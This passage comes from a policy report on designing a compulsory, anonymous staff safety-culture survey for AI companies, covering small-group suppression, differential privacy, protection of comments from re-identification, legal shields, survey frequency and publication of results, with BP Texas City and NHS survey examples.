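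A group can also pass the minimum and still expose someone. OAIC's *2025 APS Employee Census Highlights Report* (2025) shows that 6% of respondents in one team at Australia's privacy regulator rated their health as poor. Because 18 of the team's 20 people responded, that 6% is one person, and colleagues might well guess who it is. A unanimous answer exposes everyone in the team, for example if all 10 people report that they held back a safety concern. The operator can reduce both risks by printing "under 10%" or "over 90%" instead of the exact figure.

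Ten respondents per group and per question is a sensible minimum for an AI survey. The example company's safety group would easily meet it, but a team of nine testers would be too small.

### Exposure by subtraction

Withholding a small team's result doesn't protect its respondents if readers can work it out from the other results. Suppose the example company has five groups and the operator withholds only the release review team's result, because just six of its members responded.

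| Group | Respondents | Held back a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | 390 | 117 |
| Product engineering | 304 | 91 |
| Security | 98 | 26 |
| Safety group | 42 | 13 |
| Release review | Withheld | Withheld |
| Whole company | 840 | 252 |

The four published groups add up to 834 respondents, of whom 247 held back a concern. Subtracting these figures from the company totals leaves six respondents in release review, five of whom held back a concern. Their manager now knows that almost the whole team did so. The one respondent who did not hold back a concern knows how each of the other five answered.

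If the operator also withholds the security group's figures, readers can find only a combined result by subtraction, which is 31 out of 104. Anywhere from none to all six of the release review team could be among the 31. The operator might as well print the combined figure, since readers can calculate it anyway.

The Department of Defense merges a subgroup that is too small with the next smallest. A mechanical rule stops anyone from choosing a convenient merger after seeing the results. At the example company, though, this rule would merge release review with the safety group, and the inspector would lose the most useful figure in the table. An AI survey could instead fix the order of mergers in advance and put the safety group last.

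The withheld groups must also be large enough combined. In an OPM illustration, the two withheld groups contain three people and two people. If all five had given the same answer to a question, withholding each group's results would not have protected them.

Subtracting one release from another can also reveal a person's answer. If a company sees that 251 of the first 839 respondents chose an answer, and then that 252 of the first 840 did, it knows the last person chose it. A dashboard with filters creates the same danger, since a manager could compare all 42 people in the safety group with the 41 who have worked there for more than a year. Both groups pass the minimum size, but subtracting one from the other reveals the remaining person's answers. The operator should release a fixed set of tables after the survey closes and check every later request against everything already released.

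### Adding random noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person, even by combining tables. The operator adds a random number to each count before publishing it. The usual choice comes from the Laplace distribution, which makes small changes likely and large ones rare. A privacy parameter, written ε, sets the size of the noise:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 ÷ ε

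With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. One person can change a yes-or-no count by at most one, so with this noise any published figure is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely if that person answered yes as if they answered no, and vice versa. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance that an engineer had held back a concern could not become more than 73% sure from the published figure, even knowing everyone else's answer.

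The amount of noise added to a count doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it distorts percentages most in small groups. It typically shifts the result by 14 percentage points in a group of 10 and by under 0.2 points in a group of 840. The noise stays within three people 95% of the time, so if the published figure for a group of 10 is 30%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

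The survey needs more noise with every added question because each new figure reveals a little more about the same people. To keep the total privacy parameter at 1 across 12 yes-or-no questions, the operator would have to use 1/12 for each, which would make the noise 12 times as large as for a single question.

| Respondents in group | Noise with one question | Noise per question with 12 questions |
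|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 points | 170 points |
| 42 | 3.4 points | 40 points |
| 840 | 0.17 points | 2.0 points |

*(Standard deviations, in percentage points.)*

With 12 questions, the company-wide figures would still be usable, but the safety group's would be too noisy to use. Noise also makes results harder to explain. A company could dismiss a bad figure by pointing out, correctly, that it is partly random.

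For a short list of company-wide figures, merging small groups is simpler than adding noise and probably safe enough. Adding noise becomes worthwhile if the regulator wants to publish many overlapping breakdowns. Inspectors should get exact figures for groups of at least 10 and have a duty to keep them secret.

Publishing individual sets of answers, even without names, would be much riskier. OPM publishes such a file for the federal survey, but only after removing most background details and blanking out more wherever fewer than five people share the same combination of details. It does not identify any work unit below agency level with fewer than 500 respondents. By that standard, a file covering 840 respondents at an AI company could include hardly any breakdown.

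### Open-text comments

A comment can tell an inspector which test someone skipped, but the same detail may identify the author.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed how easily an AI system can exploit such details. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Li examined the 125 interviews with scientists and used a language model to find 24 that mentioned published work. An AI agent then searched the web for the publications and found the right ones for six of the 24. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

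Survey comments would be shorter than these interviews, which asked scientists to describe a research project. But a manager has clues that Li lacked, such as meeting invitations and internal messages. Other research on re-identification attacks and defences includes *AgentDoxx* (2026), *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026).

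Writing style could also identify a respondent. Li's method relied on project details, but an employer has thousands of messages from each employee and could ask a language model whose style a comment resembles. It is unclear how well this would work on two or three sentences. Having a model paraphrase the comments would hide the style but leave the details, and might change the meaning. The operator should not send comments to an AI service run by any company in the survey, but could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers.

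Existing surveys do surprisingly little to protect people who write comments. The Australian Public Service Commission removes names and profanities, then passes comments to agencies otherwise word for word if the group has at least 30 responses. In Queensland, comments go unedited to the agency's chief executive, according to the Queensland Government's *Working for Queensland anonymity and confidentiality*. If an AI company did the same, its chief executive could receive unedited comments about themselves.

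Publishing no comments is the safest choice, and the public would lose little because outsiders could not check them anyway. But comments are no use for inspection if nobody outside the operator reads them. The operator could write summaries that include only themes raised by at least 10 people. These would be useful to directors, but would omit anything only one person reported, such as an engineer who saw a failed test result disappear from a report.

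Releasing comments only to inspectors preserves that kind of evidence, but it is an exception to the rule that the regulator receives only grouped results. Respondents should therefore decide whether inspectors can read their comments. Each comment box could let them choose between "an inspector may read my words" and "use this only in summaries". Inspectors should use the comments to decide which records to request, and should never quote the comments to the company. The operator should store comments apart from the other answers, as the Victorian Public Sector Commission does, so that identifying the author of a comment does not reveal her other answers.

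### Legal shields

The proposed ban on retaliation would not stop a company from trying to identify respondents without punishing anyone. The survey statute should make any attempt to identify them an offence, whether the company searches device logs or uses a language model to work out who wrote a comment. It should also stop the company from demanding survey answers as evidence in a lawsuit, such as one brought by an employee it dismissed.

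US law on statistical confidentiality offers useful wording, but it protects companies as well as people, and a survey law should protect only people. According to the U.S. Code's *Findings*, pledges of confidentiality assure the public that information "will not be used against such individuals or organizations in any agency action". The Census Bureau's *Title 13* likewise bans publications that identify data from a particular establishment. A survey law could copy the penalties unchanged. Under the U.S. Code, an official or agent who wilfully discloses protected statistical information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

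The statute needs a separate clause to protect responses from legal demands. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality makes identifiable research data permanently immune from legal process unless the participant consents, according to NIH's *Information Protected by a CoC*. The Office of People Analytics' *About the DEOCS/Privacy Advisory* states that the US military's climate survey received one, which is a precedent for a staff survey. But a survey designed to guide inspections might not count as research, so the statute should grant the same immunity directly.

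The statute should also bar other agencies, including immigration and tax authorities, from obtaining individual answers. It should exempt these answers and the comments from freedom of information requests. Britain's survey offers weaker protection. The Cabinet Office warns that it may disclose data in response to a court order or an information request where data protection law allows.

A state legislature can offer less protection than Congress because federal courts generally apply federal rules on privileged evidence to federal claims, so a state's shield might fail in a federal case. This is another reason to use tokens, since no court can order an operator to produce a link that never existed.

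### Reports of imminent danger

A survey comment might reveal that the company is about to release a model that gave a tester working instructions for a biological weapon. The Office for National Statistics recommends a written policy on when to breach privacy to protect people. For the US military's survey, the Department of Defense's *Participant Privacy Infographic* (2024) states that the law may require the department to break confidentiality if a participant indicates that they are a threat to themselves or others.

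With tokens, the operator could not identify who wrote a comment, but it could pass the comment on. The statute should allow this without the writer's permission only if the comment describes a specific danger of death or serious injury that is likely to arise before the regulator receives the survey results. Two named officials should decide, and the comment should go to the regulator, not the company. Respondents must see this exception before they write anything. Some may then write less, but a secret exception would be worse, because its first use could destroy trust in the survey.

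The regulator will probably have questions about respondents' comments. A respondent could use her token to open an anonymous mailbox, read the questions and reply without giving her name. If a comment suggests that the respondent may harm herself, the operator can do little beyond leaving a message in the mailbox, so the survey page should list crisis helplines, as the Australian information sheet does. The page should also give a telephone number for urgent safety reports, because the operator may not read a comment until the next day.

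## Deciding how often the survey runs

A statute could require a survey every two years, every year, every quarter, or only after certain events. A possible reason to survey often is that AI companies may release new models every few months or even weeks. But working habits usually change more slowly than models do, and surveying more often does little to reveal small changes in small groups.

| Schedule | Invitations per person in two years | Age of results when the next round opens | Main drawback |
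|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 1 | 24 months | Results may predate several models |
| Every year | 2 | 12 months | A sudden decline can go unseen for months |
| Short survey every quarter | 8 | 3 months | Respondents tire, and companies have little time to act |
| After certain events | Varies | No limit | A company with no qualifying event never faces a survey |

### How quickly results go out of date

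The best evidence for quarterly rounds comes from a multinational chemical manufacturer. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, by Bergman, Payne and colleagues, linked 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites to records of incidents in the two years before and after the survey. A site's score helped to predict minor incidents for the full two years. For more severe incidents, the score was most predictive in the first month and no longer useful after three months, so the paper recommended surveying at least quarterly. *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research* (Bergman and Payne, 2018) suggested that monthly or even weekly rounds would be better.

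This advice goes beyond the evidence. The study used only one survey, so it cannot show that a second one three months later would have predicted the next severe incidents. Bergman and colleagues also acknowledge that, with 42 sites, they may have read too much into small fluctuations. The scores may also have gone out of date because the company fixed the problems at sites that had severe incidents, which would be a weak reason to survey everyone again. The worst incidents, which are the closest parallel to an AI catastrophe, were too rare to study.

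Results from England's National Health Service suggest that attitudes change slowly. The share of staff who felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them fell from 61.83% to 60.29% in the 2025 survey, according to Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) reports that two of 21 sub-scores worsened and none improved. A fall of 1.5 points is well beyond chance in a survey with over 760,000 respondents. At the example company, a decline at that pace would take about three years to distinguish from chance. But individual hospitals can change faster than the national average, and a new chief executive could probably change an AI company's priorities within months.

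### What a change in the results can show

Two calculations help to decide how often a survey is worth running. One gives the margin of error for a group on the day of the survey:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, n is the number of respondents and N is the number of staff in the group. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level. The last term, the finite population correction, shrinks the margin when most of the group has responded and makes it zero when everyone has. For the example safety group, the margin is 1.96 × 0.071 × 0.55, or about 8 percentage points. The share who held back a concern is probably between 22% and 38% if the 18 people who did not respond are similar to the 42 who did. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 22% to 52%.

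The other calculation gives the smallest change between two rounds that stands out from chance:

smallest clear change = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This formula treats the rounds as independent samples. It omits the correction because the regulator wants to know whether conditions in the group have changed, and even a complete set of answers would vary somewhat with who had recently joined or happened to run into a problem. For the safety group, the formula gives about 20 percentage points, so the share would have to rise from 30% to about 50% before an inspector could be fairly confident that conditions had worsened.

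| | Safety group | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 42 of 60 | 840 of 1,200 |
| Margin of error in one round | 8 points | 2 points |
| Smallest clear change between rounds | 20 points | 4 points |
| True change with an 80% chance of detection | 28 points | 6 points |

The last row is larger because a true change of exactly 20 points would produce a measured change below the threshold about half the time. Smaller changes could be meaningful if the same people respond in both rounds and tend to repeat their answers. However, an operator that uses one-time tokens cannot check this because it cannot link a person's answers across rounds.

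The smallest change the survey can detect depends on how many people respond, not on how often it runs. If the share of the safety group who hold back concerns rose steadily by 12 points a year, it would take 20 months to rise by a detectable 20 points. Quarterly surveys would pick this up at 21 months and annual surveys at 24, so six extra surveys would let the regulator learn of the rise three months sooner.

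Frequent rounds also produce more false alarms. At the 95% level, about one comparison in 20 will look like a real change even when nothing has changed. Comparing answers to all 12 core questions with the previous round's would produce an average of 0.6 false alarms per group each year if rounds are annual and 2.4 if they are quarterly.

Most of the core questions about events cover the past 12 months, which also makes a quarterly survey difficult. Nine of those months would overlap with the previous round, so staff could report the same skipped test in four different rounds. Asking about the past three months would avoid the overlap but leave very few cases. If each person who held back a concern did so once, at a random time of year, an annual rate of 30% would become 7.5% a quarter, or about three people in the safety group. A survey every two years would miss half the period if it kept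 the 12-month questions, and questions about 24 months would be harder to answer from memory.

### Fatigue and time to act

To reduce survey fatigue, Bergman and Payne propose asking fewer than 10 questions or inviting each person only to every second, third or fourth round. Short surveys can still be informative, since the chemical company's scores came from eight questions. Rotation works less well for small groups. If a quarter of the safety group's usual respondents took part each time, only 10 or 11 people would answer, and the smallest clear change would be about 39 points. One fewer response could take the group below the minimum size for reporting.

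We don't know how much survey fatigue quarterly rounds would cause at an AI company. But if they cut the response rate from 70% to 50%, the range of possible values for the true share of all staff who would give a particular answer would widen from 30 percentage points to 50. More recent figures would not make up for that added uncertainty.

Companies also need time to act on the results. The NHS survey in England closed on November 28, 2025, and NHS England (2026) published the results on March 11, more than three months later. A survey of a few thousand AI staff should take less time to process, perhaps six weeks. A company might then need a month to discuss the results with staff and several more to hire testers or change how it approves releases. If the survey ran quarterly, the next round would start before most of this had happened. Staff who see the same questions again with nothing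 changed may decide that answering is pointless.

An annual survey leaves enough time for most repairs. A two-year interval would allow more, but the regulator would have to wait two years after the first survey to measure any change.

### The US hospital compromise

Under the Patient Safety Structural Measure, American hospitals can survey their safety culture every year, or every two years with a shorter "pulse" survey of selected units in between. The measure is a set of 25 statements about safety practices, one of which covers these surveys. It belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the country's largest public health insurance programmes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026) says pulse surveys typically have 5 to 15 questions. The full survey must use a validated questionnaire, meaning one that researchers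 have tested, but the pulse survey need not.

Hospitals had until May 18, 2026 to submit their first answers, which covered 2025, and CMS planned to publish the scores in fall 2026. The measure is a weak mandate. Hospitals that fail to report will lose some of their Medicare payment increase, according to the Missouri Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Structural Measures*, but a hospital can answer "no" to every statement without penalty. The statements fall into five groups of five, and a hospital scores a point for each group in which it answers "yes" to every statement. CMS publishes only the total, so a patient who sees a score of four out of five cannot tell whether the hospital surveys its staff.

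To keep a short version comparable with the full one, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) tells hospitals using its widely used *SOPS® Hospital Survey* to choose whole topics, include every question on each and keep the original order. An AI regulator could do the same by, for instance, including all the core questions on raising concerns and release pressure. AHRQ also allows hospitals to give the full survey to selected units in the years between hospital-wide surveys.

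AHRQ's database of hospital results moved from annual to two-yearly collection with its 2014 edition. In *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, Famolaro, Yount and colleagues (2016) had results from more than one round for 326 of 680 hospitals, and counted how many areas of safety culture had changed by at least five percentage points. That cut-off is reasonable for a single question at a typical hospital in the database, because with the average of 658 respondents, 30% of whom give a particular answer, the smallest clear change is about five points. The same cut-off would be far too low for a single ward, which has fewer respondents.

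Surveying selected units between full rounds therefore focuses on the groups in which change is hardest to detect. These extra rounds can still show how serious a problem is at the time. If 60% of the safety group said they had held back a concern, an inspector would have reason to visit, whatever the previous figure was.

### Rounds after particular events

Bergman and colleagues suggest that survey results go out of date sooner when leaders leave, when the organisation suffers a shock or when work moves quickly. All three are common at AI companies. The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they had no data on staff turnover or on how the chemical company responded to incidents.

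A major release is a poor reason for an extra round. If a company released a model every six weeks, its staff would receive eight or nine surveys a year. The company could also avoid a round by calling a new model a minor update. Surveying staff before a release might catch a skipped test in time, but staff would know that their answers could delay the launch, and this would influence some of their answers.

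A serious incident is a better reason, because it is rarer and staff will remember the weeks before it. However, the injury studies found that incidents can themselves lower opinions of safety, so a bad result afterwards would not prove that the culture had been poor beforehand. The operator should therefore ask mainly about events, such as whether anyone had raised the problem, and should wait a week or two so that the survey does not take engineers away from the emergency.

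The departure of safety leaders may be the most useful occasion for an extra round, because departures can make later results look better. Suppose all 60 people in the safety group respond, and 18 of them (30%) have held back a concern. Ten people then resign, including eight of the 18. Of the 50 who remain, 10 (20%) have held back a concern, so the result looks better although nothing has improved. A prompt extra round that also invites the people who left would show the regulator what the next annual survey might miss. The statute would need to define such a departure in a way that a company could not avoid by changing job titles, such as the loss of the most senior person responsible for model safety, or of 15% of the safety group within three months.

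The EU's code of practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires companies to update other documents by fixed deadlines and after certain events. Signatories must update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, it meets the code's test for being similarly safe or safer, or the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. A serious incident or near miss can require an earlier update.

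Six months would be too short an interval for a full staff survey. A few specialists can revise a model report when the model changes, but a survey takes up the whole workforce's time, and a new model does not necessarily change staff habits. The code's rule for safety frameworks is a closer parallel. Signatories must assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework, so the latest survey results would be useful evidence.

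### Fixed and surprise dates

A company that knows the survey date can prepare for it. Managers might announce bonuses the week before, or put off an unpopular decision until the survey closes. Some preparation is harmless or even welcome, such as answering old safety reports. The 12-month questions limit what a company can gain by preparing, because a pleasant month does not change whether staff saw someone skip a test in the spring. Answers to opinion questions are easier to influence.

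Surprise dates would make it harder for companies to prepare, but they would also make comparisons between companies less reliable. One company might receive the survey in the final week before a launch and another in a quiet month, and the difference in their scores could simply reflect tiredness. The NHS survey avoids much of this problem by taking place at the same time each year.

A sensible compromise is for the statute to set an eight-week season and for the operator to pick the opening date at random within it. All companies should start on the same day and get a week's notice. They would need to keep their staff lists up to date throughout the season. The season should avoid the main holidays, but it cannot avoid every company's launches, so the operator should report any major release that happened during the survey alongside the results.

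### An annual survey with a reserve power

The full survey should run every year, and the regulator should be able to order one extra round at a company between annual surveys. The extra round should have no more than 10 questions, all from the core, and should include every core question on each topic it covers. Questions about events should ask about the period since the last annual survey. Because that period is shorter than a year, the operator should keep the answers to those questions out of the annual trend.

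The regulator should have to order an extra round within 30 days of learning of the event that prompted it, and give written reasons based on a list of events in the statute. Otherwise it could use repeated surveys to harass a company it disliked, or wait until bad news had faded. An order could also damage a company's reputation before anyone had answered a question. To reduce that stigma, the operator could choose one company at random each year for an extra round, with no suspicion of wrongdoing required.

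The random round would also help detect whether a company had prepared for the annual survey. If only the opinion questions came out much worse than in the annual survey, the company might have made a temporary effort to look good to staff around the announced dates, though a recent setback could have the same effect. With about six companies, each would face a random round roughly once every six years. The limit of two changed core questions should apply to each year, not each round, so that an extra survey doesn't let the questionnaire change faster.

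## Deciding what is published and what only regulators see

Each annual round will produce hundreds of figures about every company, and legislators must decide who can see which ones. The regulator needs detailed results because inspection is the survey's main purpose. A sensible compromise is to publish a few company-wide figures under each company's name and share results for separate groups of staff only with the regulator, the board and the auditor. There is little evidence that publishing results improves companies' conduct, so legislators should not require it where it would make staff much less candid.

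### Five levels of openness

| Level | What outsiders would learn about the example company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | Nothing | Nobody can tell whether the regulator ignored a bad result |
| Industry average | Across six companies, 30% of respondents held back a safety concern | Readers cannot tell a bad company from a good one |
| Named company figures | 30% of its 840 respondents held back a concern | Newspapers will rank the companies |
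| Named results by division | 117 of 390 respondents in model training and 13 of 42 in the safety group held back a concern | Colleagues will know which manager a bad figure concerns |
| Individual answers for researchers | One row of answers per respondent, without names | A combination of answers may identify someone |

Readers learn little from an industry average when the industry has only about six companies. If 24% of respondents at each of five companies and 60% at a sixth of the same size had held back a concern, the average would be 30%. The sixth company would face no public pressure, and the other five would look worse than they were.

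Researchers could do useful work with individual answers, such as checking whether staff at different companies understand a question in the same way. Publishing these answers would be too risky, but the operator could let approved researchers analyse them on its own computers and check every table before releasing it.

### The case for publishing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. That argument is about disclosure by AI companies in general, not staff surveys. A published survey would influence developers mainly through people who can take their labour or money elsewhere.

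Recruits are probably the most important of these. Experienced AI researchers can often choose between employers, but they won't learn from a job interview whether staff are afraid to object to a release. The State of AI describes one employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A published survey would let others check such a reputation before they accept an offer.

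Customers could ask about the results before signing a contract, though many will care more about price and performance. Investors may have less influence than expected. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Investors who disliked a survey result could sell their shares but could not easily replace the management.

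Publication is also a check on the regulator. If only the regulator knows that most of a company's staff held back safety concerns, it can choose not to act without anyone asking why.

The staff survey that BP completed at its Texas City refinery two months before the 2005 explosion shows how little private results can achieve. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. The refinery's managers accepted the findings and presented the main ones to two senior BP executives in February 2005. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the plant's leader summarised the survey for supervisors, while noting that the refinery had just had its most profitable year. He also reported that BP's refining executives had "high praise" for the site's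 response on safety culture. Publishing the survey in January might not have prevented the accident, because two months was probably too short to repair an ageing refinery, but it would have given people outside the company a chance to press BP for a faster response.

### The panel on BP's US refineries

BP's next survey was public. After the explosion, the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture at its five US refineries. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, made on behalf of the CSB, acknowledges that BP commissioned and paid for the review. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the review panel.

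The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) surveyed employees and contractors at all five refineries over two weeks in May 2006. It wrote its own questionnaire because it found no suitable one for process safety, the prevention of events such as leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. The questionnaire had 65 statements, and respondents could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree or choose a question mark. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) took part.

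The panel published results by refinery and type of job. The table gives the percentage of respondents who disagreed or tended to disagree with three of the statements.

| Statement and group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages raising process safety concerns (operators) | 8 | 1 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| After an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than assigning blame (operators) | 16 | 7 | 46 | 50 | 25 |
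| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear (operators) | 21 | 14 | 43 | 52 | 16 |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear (contractors) | 35 | 45 | 32 | 49 | 46 |

Operators at Toledo gave worse answers than those at Texas City on all three statements, although the explosion had happened at Texas City. A company-wide average would have hidden this difference. In 2025, the CSB linked the lessons of Texas City to a fatal fire at the Toledo refinery in 2022, but that fire came far too long after the survey for the answers to count as a successful prediction.

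Cherry Point had the best results among operators, but 45% of its contractors said they could not safely challenge refinery management. An inspector who relied on the refinery's good reputation would have missed the contractors' concerns.

The panel also presented the survey results alongside other evidence, such as reports to BP's confidential hotline. The hotline received two process safety concerns from BP's US refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it, and some who knew of it doubted that it was anonymous. An AI regulator could likewise publish the number of reports a company's internal channel received next to the share of survey respondents who held back a concern.

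The panel withheld results for groups of fewer than 15 people and marked those with fewer than 25. It described the answers as perceptions rather than facts, and did not treat any percentage as definitive proof of a strong or weak culture. It said it could not tell whether BP was better or worse than other oil companies, because nobody had asked their staff the same questions. BP could comment on the report's factual accuracy, but the panel alone decided the final content.

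### What happened after publication

The panel told BP to share the results with staff, refinery by refinery, within six months, and to run another survey about a year after the report. According to Chemical Processing, the panel also wanted BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and to report publicly on progress every year. BP gave the job to L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*.

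The record at Texas City over the next two years was poor. *Timeline of Events Related to the BP Texas City Refinery Monitoring Inspection*, from the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists three deaths there between June 2007 and October 2008. In one, the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP employee. In October 2009 OSHA proposed penalties of $87.4 million, partly because BP had failed to correct earlier violations. The CSB noted at the time that BP had still not appointed a board member with expertise in refinery safety, a step the CSB had recommended in 2007. By 2025, however, the CSB had successfully closed all 12 of its recommendations to BP.

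These events cannot show what the survey achieved. It was one part of a long report, and BP was also dealing with fines, lawsuits and the CSB's own investigation. The refinery might have done even worse without the publicity.

Publication had some influence on other companies. Many oil companies began voluntary internal audits, and some assessed their safety culture, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*. But few borrowed the panel's questionnaire, although the panel had printed it in full. *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list in February 2009. Only 8% responded, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most. Even so, only about 35% of respondents at processing companies who answered the question said their employer had used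 any of the panel's questions. The most common reasons respondents gave for their employer not using them were that the questions were irrelevant to the organisation or that the respondents doubted the benefits.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that companies seen as putting production ahead of safety were somewhat less likely to survey their staff about safety (a correlation of −0.23). This is a reason to make a survey compulsory, since a published example seems to appeal most to companies that already care about safety.

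England's National Health Service publishes staff survey results for each of its organisations every year, yet the share of staff who felt safe to speak up fell in the 2025 survey. It might have fallen further without publication. No study appears to have compared organisations whose survey results were published with similar ones whose results stayed private, and six or so AI companies would be too small a sample to settle whether publication helps.

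### Answering the objections

The most serious objection is that staff will be less frank if they expect to read their answers in a newspaper. The BP survey is mildly reassuring. Its respondents knew they were answering a high-profile outside panel, yet 60% of maintenance workers at Toledo (a group of fewer than 25) said that management cared at least as much about blame as about correcting hazards. But they may have been more willing to speak because 15 people had recently died at a sister refinery, and AI staff may have more money at stake.

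A regulator could check whether publication is affecting the answers by comparing the first public round with the trial round, whose results would stay private. If answers to the published core questions improved sharply at every company while answers to unpublished questions on the same topics did not, the most likely explanation would be that staff or managers had started shaping answers to improve the published scores. This problem matters even more when scores trigger inspections. The regulator could respond by publishing fewer figures. Respondents should also know before they start which questions will have their results published.

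Misleading rankings are easier to prevent. Suppose that at each of six companies, 30% of staff hold back a concern in a typical year and 840 people respond to the survey. Chance alone would typically put the best company at about 28% and the worst at 32%. For six safety groups with 42 respondents each, the typical figures would be 21% and 39%, and a newspaper could easily report that gap as a real difference.

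The operator should therefore print the uncertainty next to the result. For the example company, the entry would read: "30% of respondents held back a safety concern (28% to 32% allowing for chance). 70% of staff responded. The share of all staff could be from 21% to 51%." The operator should list companies alphabetically and state which differences between them are too small to mean anything. For opinion questions, it should publish only each company's trend until tests show that staff at different companies use the answer scale the same way.

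There should be no overall score. Someone would have to decide how much a skipped test counts compared with a case of retaliation, and no evidence supports any particular weighting. A single score would also make problems like the one among Cherry Point's contractors harder to find. BP had already made a similar mistake when it treated its falling injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe.

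Some results could help an attacker, such as a finding that 40% of a company's security staff say known flaws stay open past their deadlines. The regulator should never publish results from the security staff's module, and should be able to delay publishing a core figure for up to six months if releasing it would expose a specific weakness. It should have to announce any delay, so that a company could not use security as a permanent excuse.

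A company should also be able to reply. A reorganisation the week before the survey might explain a bad result, and readers should know about it. The regulator could print an optional reply of up to 500 words beside the figures. The reply should not speculate about who gave the bad answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, similarly recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions.

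### Staff shares and stock listings

Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of her employer's stock, and the company loses 1% of its value for every 10-point rise in the published percentage of respondents who held back a concern. (The real effect is unknown and might be zero.) With 840 respondents, truthfully reporting that she held back a concern raises the figure by 0.12 points and costs her about $240. That is unlikely to silence someone with a serious worry. But if all 1,200 staff own as much stock as she does, her answer costs them about $286,000 in total. Pressure from colleagues is therefore a bigger danger than her own financial loss, and the ban on coaching should cover colleagues as well as managers.

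A stock market listing could make this better or worse. Staff could see the share price fall on the day the results came out. But a listing could also allow some Anthropic employees to sell shares they have earned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and those who sell will have less to lose from a bad result. Staff are often barred from selling for several months after a listing, so the first survey after a listing may be the most affected.

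The company may also have duties to its investors. Under American law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company does not have to announce every material fact immediately, but it must not mislead investors, and people who know material facts before the public does must not trade on them. Whether a survey result was material would depend on how bad it was and whether it threatened a major product.

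Anthropic's IPO filing already covers safety at length. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Despite the filing's length, Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

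A survey could make such warnings legally riskier. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as merely possible after it has occurred. If a prospectus warned that staff "might" hesitate to raise safety concerns, and the directors had a survey in which 30% of respondents said they had already withheld one, investors could have grounds to sue.

If only the regulator and the company ever saw the results, the risk of insider trading would be greater, because directors could hold price-sensitive information for years. Publishing the results on a fixed date largely removes this risk. The regulator should release the figures to staff and the public at the same time, after stock markets close, and anyone who has seen them earlier should not trade until then.

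Publishing the survey results would also partly answer a wider complaint about the filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and that AI needs a second prospectus, for the public. Survey results would fit well in such a document.

### Trade secrets and public records

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The share of staff who held back a concern hardly fits this definition, since a competitor could not use it to build a better model. Detailed results are more likely to qualify. If the published results of a survey module showed that testers of an unreleased model ran out of time, competitors would learn that the model existed.

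American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets unless another law authorises them to. A statute that requires publication would provide that authority. It should specify from the start which survey figures will be published, because a government that promises secrecy and then publishes a trade secret may have to compensate the owner.

Public records laws, which let anyone request government documents, could lead to too little disclosure or too much. They usually exempt confidential business information, and a regulator embarrassed by a result might use that exemption to withhold it. But without a clear exemption for the detailed results, a journalist could obtain one extra table and work out a small team's answers by subtraction. A state university that ran the survey might have to answer such requests too. California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports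 and covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a drafter could extend that wording to the survey.

The statute should therefore say that:

- the listed company-wide figures are public and are not trade secrets, and anyone may ask a court to enforce the publication date;
- all other survey results are exempt from public records requests, whoever holds them;
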